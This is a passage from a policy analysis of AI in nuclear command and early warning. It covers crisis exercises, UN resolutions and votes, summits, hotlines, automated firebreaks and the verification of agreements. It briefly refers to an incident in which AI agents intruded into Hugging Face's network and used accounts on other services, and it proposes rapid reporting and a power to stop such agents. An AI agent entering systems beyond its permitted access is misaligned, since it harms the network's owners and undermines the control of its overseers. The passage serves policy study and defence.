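CISA held exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024, and STRATCOM regularly rehearses nuclear operations. It isn't publicly known whether any government has practised an incident that combines the two. Militaries keep many scenarios secret, so one may well have done so. The Institute for Security and Technology held a crisis exercise with AI executives and former officials. Former officials can show how people might react, but their participation can't test whether current duty officers have the right telephone numbers.

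CNAS recommends regular exercises for government, companies and nonprofit groups, and a permanent process for learning from real incidents. The case of the nuclear contractor would make a good exercise. Organisers could give news of the incident to one AI company at night, tell nobody else, and time how long the news took to reach the contractor, the FBI and STRATCOM. They could then add a false report blaming China.

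### Are the existing plans enough?

One can argue that governments need no special plan for AI. A contractor disconnects an infected computer the same way whether a criminal, a foreign spy or an AI agent is using it. The Energy Department's on-call teams for nuclear and radiological emergencies can measure radiation without knowing what caused the leak. Plans that work for any cause are also easier to practise, and another lead agency could add to the confusion. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew whose agent was responsible, which is good evidence for this view.

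The argument holds for the damaged network and any release of radiation, but it is weaker for the source of the attack. Disconnecting one victim doesn't stop an agent running elsewhere, and OpenAI's agents had also used accounts on several other services. Existing plans also rely on investigators to identify the attacker, which can take weeks. When the attacker is a company's own model, the company may be able to identify it in an hour by checking its records, but only if it knows to look and whom to call.

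Governments could therefore deal with much of the problem by making a modest addition to their existing cyber and nuclear plans. They could require AI companies to report within hours when an agent enters someone else's network, set up a single number to call, and name an official who can order the agent stopped. The reporting requirement would produce some false alarms and embarrass some companies, but it would have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody was hurt and California's law required no report.

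## Agreements and crisis channels between states

A country that has tested its own warning software for years can still face a crisis caused by an error in another country's software. Suppose an AI tool in China's early-warning system misreads satellite data and reports an American launch. China raises its alert level and moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons. American sensors correctly detect these preparations, and the US president has to decide whether China is preparing an attack or reacting to a mistake. Only China's leaders could answer that, and they may not yet know that their system is wrong.

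American and Chinese engineers can't test each other's warning software. Agreements and crisis channels could supply some of the missing information, but states have agreed on very little so far.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico proposed it, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The resolution isn't legally binding, but it "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out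 those policies. It also calls for confidence-building measures (steps such as notification or information-sharing that make states less likely to misread one another).

The Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every state with nuclear weapons either opposed the resolution or abstained, and these are the states it aims to restrain. China, India and Pakistan are not among the listed opponents, so they must have abstained.

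The British and French votes aren't evidence that the two countries have dropped their pledge of human control, even though the resolution cites that pledge. The resolution covers NC3 systems as a whole, while the pledge covers only "critical" actions. The resolution also treats human control as a temporary measure until nuclear weapons are gone. Either difference could put off a government that intends to keep its weapons.

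In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee approved a broader resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. The United States opposed it, saying the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. Klare considers the new position consistent with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

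Russia argues that it is too early to discuss how to govern AI because countries don't yet share an understanding of the subject, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Russia is right that the terms are vague, but the nuclear resolution asks states to work on that problem.

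Some governments without nuclear weapons have the opposite worry, that a promise of human control might make human use of nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their officials told researchers this in private. Su and colleagues say such doubts led the United States to drop the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI. A text strong enough for these governments is therefore likely to lose the support of nuclear states. The ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also identifies this as one of the resolution's main limits.

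The UN's later meetings have mostly produced discussion. Governments and campaign groups held an "informal exchange" on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). In November, separate talks on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed since 2014, ended with a plan for more talks but no firm commitment, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026).

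On 4 December, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Campaigners said the conference had still influenced them, and pointed to a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law. Those steps concern past tests, so they are weak evidence that the conference will affect how either country uses AI.

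### Conferences, summits and direct talks

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members include the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises and almost every country without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without consensus, the third in a row to fail. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in November that members failed to agree even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. If they can't agree on those, they are unlikely to agree on new rules for AI.

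The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) initially went further. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that included human control of nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues treat Pakistan's endorsement as a notable exception, because India and Pakistan have mostly discussed military AI without mentioning nuclear forces. China did not endorse the blueprint. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

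The five recognised nuclear-weapon states also meet by themselves. They held consultations in autumn 2026, according to Arms Control Today, but there is no public evidence that they agreed on anything about AI. A year earlier, Su and colleagues found that the five had broadly accepted human control as an unwritten norm but had never jointly declared it.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without issuing a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No later public agreement between the two countries appears to extend this principle to warning systems or advice. CNAS warned in 2025 that progress would be hard because relations were strained and Beijing was coordinating more with Moscow. It recommended raising AI in talks on nuclear risks and nuclear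 risks in talks on AI.

The United States and Russia have lost much of their older arms control system. New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, data exchanges and a commission where technical staff could settle disputes. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty had no rules on AI, but the commission would have been a natural place to discuss early-warning software because its members already knew each other's forces.

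### What states could agree on

Diplomats would need shared definitions before they could agree on much else. Su and colleagues found that China uses the term NC3 mainly for the software and applications in its technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for detecting threats, planning and directing forces. If both countries promised to keep AI out of "NC3", the United States might think the promise covered warning satellites and China might not. "Human control" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a person must approve each action or only that a person watches and can step in. Negotiators could avoid some of this confusion by listing functions, such as "assessing whether a missile launch is an attack", and stating what a person has to do in each.

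States could then declare which uses of AI they rule out. SIPRI's report suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an early goal, since no state is thought to operate one. Russia is reportedly developing a possible example, Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The ban might have to cover every autonomous craft that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon, because a state could otherwise call its drone conventional and change the warhead later. A ban that broad would appeal much less to armed forces that want such drones for conventional war. Drafters would also have to distinguish a drone that chooses its own route or target from a ballistic missile, which nobody steers after launch either.

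A declaration could also commit states not to let AI choose nuclear warning sites as targets. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025. Russia could have read the attacks as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike, although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. But an agreement among the nuclear powers alone wouldn't have applied to Ukraine.

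An agreement to report incidents would help in the kind of crisis described at the start of this section. A state whose software had raised a false alarm would tell its rivals what had happened and what its forces were doing. Rivals have made similar agreements before. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance, and India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to inform each other of accidents with nuclear weapons.

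Agreements between states can leave dangerous gaps. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody was killed, but India took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly. The two countries' agreement on missile tests covers only ballistic missiles, and their agreement on nuclear accidents didn't clearly apply to a missile without a warhead. An AI error that put forces on alert without launching anything could also fall outside most existing agreements.

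A message also helps only as far as the other side can believe it. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a rival's bombers take off and officers put the chance of an attack at 10%. An innocent rival would send an explanation 90% of the time, and an attacker would send the same explanation 50% of the time to deceive them. Receiving it should lower the officers' estimate only to about 6%. If the explanation includes something they can check, such as when the bombers will turn back, and only 5% of attackers could send one that passes the check, the estimate should fall below 1%.

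Better messages, however, make silence more alarming. In the second case, officers who heard nothing would have to raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to about 51%, because an innocent rival would usually have explained itself. A broken communications link could therefore look like evidence of an attack. A notification agreement needs a reliable channel and a rule for telling the other side when that channel is down.

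Exchanges on testing would be less urgent but might prevent some incidents. Two governments could compare how they test officers and software working together, or how they check that two warning sources don't share a fault, without showing each other the software. They would probably keep error rates secret, since a rival who knew which objects fooled a warning system could build decoys to match. Perry World House argues that the commercial origins of AI make such exchanges easier, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public. Governments could refer to those without describing a secret programme. This would work for general methods, but commercial standards barely cover missile warning.

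### Hotlines that work in a crisis

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because their messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text because leaders could misunderstand each other on the telephone. Text has a new advantage now that AI can imitate a leader's voice, though the receiver still needs codes to confirm who sent a message. The two countries added a link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su and colleagues suggest similar links for AI incidents, and think one could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan.

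India and Pakistan have already shown that a simple hotline can help while false information is spreading. In May 2025, a call between their military operations chiefs led to the ceasefire that ended their conflict. By contrast, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though the equipment worked.

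Most hotlines connect only two capitals and depend on a few cables or satellites, which war, a cyber attack or a technical fault could disable. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a supplement called CATALINK, which would let leaders of several nuclear-armed states exchange short messages. Each leader would have a simple device with very little software, leaving less for hackers to attack. Messages could travel over several kinds of network, so they could still get through if one failed. The design would be open so that every government could inspect the equipment for spyware, since no nuclear state would trust a sealed device from a rival.

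CATALINK could make states less likely to lose contact and be alarmed by the silence, but it couldn't make a leader answer or tell the truth. A channel shared by several states might also carry conflicting accounts of the same event, and staff would have only minutes to sort them out. Regular test messages would help officers learn what normal traffic looks like and notice faults before a crisis. No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted the system.

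### Three approaches to an agreement

Many of these ideas are years old. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which the US State Department sponsored, proposed confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command. More recent projects disagree mainly about where to begin.

SIPRI's October 2025 report starts from risks that states with and without nuclear weapons both recognise. It offers the widest range of measures, from definitions and national declarations to a statement by the UN Security Council. SIPRI considers a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic while relations between states are so poor. The report instead recommends small bilateral or multilateral talks to reduce risks, and existing forums such as REAIM to try out ideas. The small talks seem sensible, but REAIM has become a less promising place to try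 out ideas since the United States and China declined to endorse its 2026 document.

Perry World House focuses more on what particular governments would accept, looking for measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington could support. It doubts that Cold War arms control, which two superpowers built for themselves, can be adapted to three large nuclear powers. It thinks governments' interest in managing AI could revive cooperation on nuclear risks, and that they may agree more easily on issues that involve both AI and nuclear risks than on either subject alone. The UN votes and the Spanish summit are evidence against this, though a government can reject a public text and still agree to a private exchange with a rival.

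The Firebreaks project focuses most directly on nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network run it. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes the project's aim as a "comprehensive menu of specific options" for AI safety in nuclear operations.

The Arms Control Association has proposed technical talks on automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a command system might hold any change in alert level that came from software until two officers had confirmed it. Engineers would have to ensure that the firebreak never blocked a genuine presidential order. The association also wants a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control, and an end to plans for prompt retaliation. Ending those plans would give leaders more time than any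 software rule could, but the US government shows no sign of agreeing to do so.

An earlier project at the European Leadership Network proposed halting the use of high-risk AI models until states had agreed on a framework for judging the risks. Officials would discuss human control of the less dangerous models, while outside experts worked on technical questions such as how to assure that control. The network's more recent *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out that AI is difficult to treat like a weapon because states can count and destroy warheads, but AI is already part of intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The paper therefore favours crisis communications, longer decision times and fail-safe reviews while disarmament talks continue.

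### Can anyone verify a promise about software?

The most serious objection to an agreement on nuclear AI is that neither side could tell whether the other was keeping it. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, and under New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but a warning centre looks the same from outside whether or not it uses AI. Even if inspectors could examine the software, its owner could replace it after they left.

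Inspection could also make the inspected state less safe, because a rival that studied its warning software closely enough to confirm what it did might also learn how to fool it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), a paper that Perry World House cites. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack, and for many weapons no level of inspection does both. Nuclear command software may be one of the worst cases.

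Sceptics have a strong example in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme after joining it. A country that believed a false promise about AI could relax its own precautions.

Some promises have been useful without verification. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. The targets were software settings that crews could change back within minutes, and neither side could check the other's. The agreement did almost nothing to prevent a deliberate attack. But the United States set its missiles to land in the ocean, so an accidental American launch would probably have killed far fewer people, whatever Russia did with its own missiles.

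The value of a measure therefore depends on what happens if the other side cheats.

| Measure | Can a rival check it? | What remains if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Little to check | Honest messages are still easier to understand |
| Hotline | Yes, with test messages | It still carries honest messages, but a liar can use it too |
| Notification of incidents | Partly, with satellites and radar | Little, and a false message could delay a response |
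| Declaration of excluded uses | Hardly | Little, and it may give false reassurance |
| Automated firebreak | Hardly | Each state is still safer from its own errors |
| Rules for drones near nuclear forces | Often, by watching them | Rivals may see the violation and respond |

Shared definitions, hotlines and firebreaks are the strongest options because a state benefits from them even if it distrusts its rival. Fail-safe reviews have the same advantage. An unverified ban on AI in warning centres is the weakest option. A public declaration could still give legislators and auditors a standard to hold their own armed forces to, but this works better in democracies than in Russia or North Korea.

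Rules about behaviour avoid part of the problem because they cover what machines visibly do, not the code inside them. Su and colleagues take as a model the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, which set rules for how ships and aircraft behaved near each other. Each side could see when the other broke them. A modern version could require armed drones to keep a set distance from missile submarines or nuclear bases. It would work less well underwater, where drones are hard to see and a state may not want to reveal where its submarines are. Undersea encounters are a growing concern. Australia, Britain and the United States have planned tests of AI that processes sonar data to help track Chinese submarines, and a state that fears losing its submarines has more reason to launch quickly.

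### Do militaries adopt AI slowly enough?

Another common objection is that AI changes so fast that an agreement would be out of date before anyone signed it. Perry World House replies that how fast militaries can adopt AI matters more than how fast AI itself advances. A new model has little effect on a nuclear force until officers have trained with it, commanders have changed their procedures and engineers have connected it to other equipment. Because this is slow, the centre argues, an agreement reached now would govern abilities that militaries will still be developing for years.

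Agreements on AI in nuclear warning should use rules that suit both old and new models, because nuclear forces can keep old technology for a long time. American nuclear forces used floppy disks until 2019. A rule that a warning assessment must include the original sensor readings would make as much sense for a model from 2030 as for one from 2026.

The argument is weaker for tools that reach nuclear forces indirectly, such as the software that processes satellite images for targeting. Once such a tool is in place, its supplier can replace its model far faster than the military adopted the original.

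Cyber attackers can use new AI tools without waiting for a nuclear organisation to adopt them. An agreement that defined dangerous cyber tools by what models could do in early 2026 would have been obsolete by December, when the Zero Energy results came out. A ban on intrusions into nuclear command networks would still apply whatever tools the intruder used, though proving who was responsible would be difficult.

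Slow adoption of AI helps only if diplomats can agree on rules before militaries deploy it. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for twelve years without agreeing on binding rules. Many armies have put such weapons into service in less time. Perry World House acknowledges that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new. But by the time they know what they want from it, they may have built it into systems they are unwilling to change.

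Two governments can reach a small agreement much faster than the UN can negotiate a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. An agreement to report AI incidents over existing hotlines could be almost as simple, and it wouldn't need to name any particular technology. The two governments could review it each year and add new kinds of incident as they came up.
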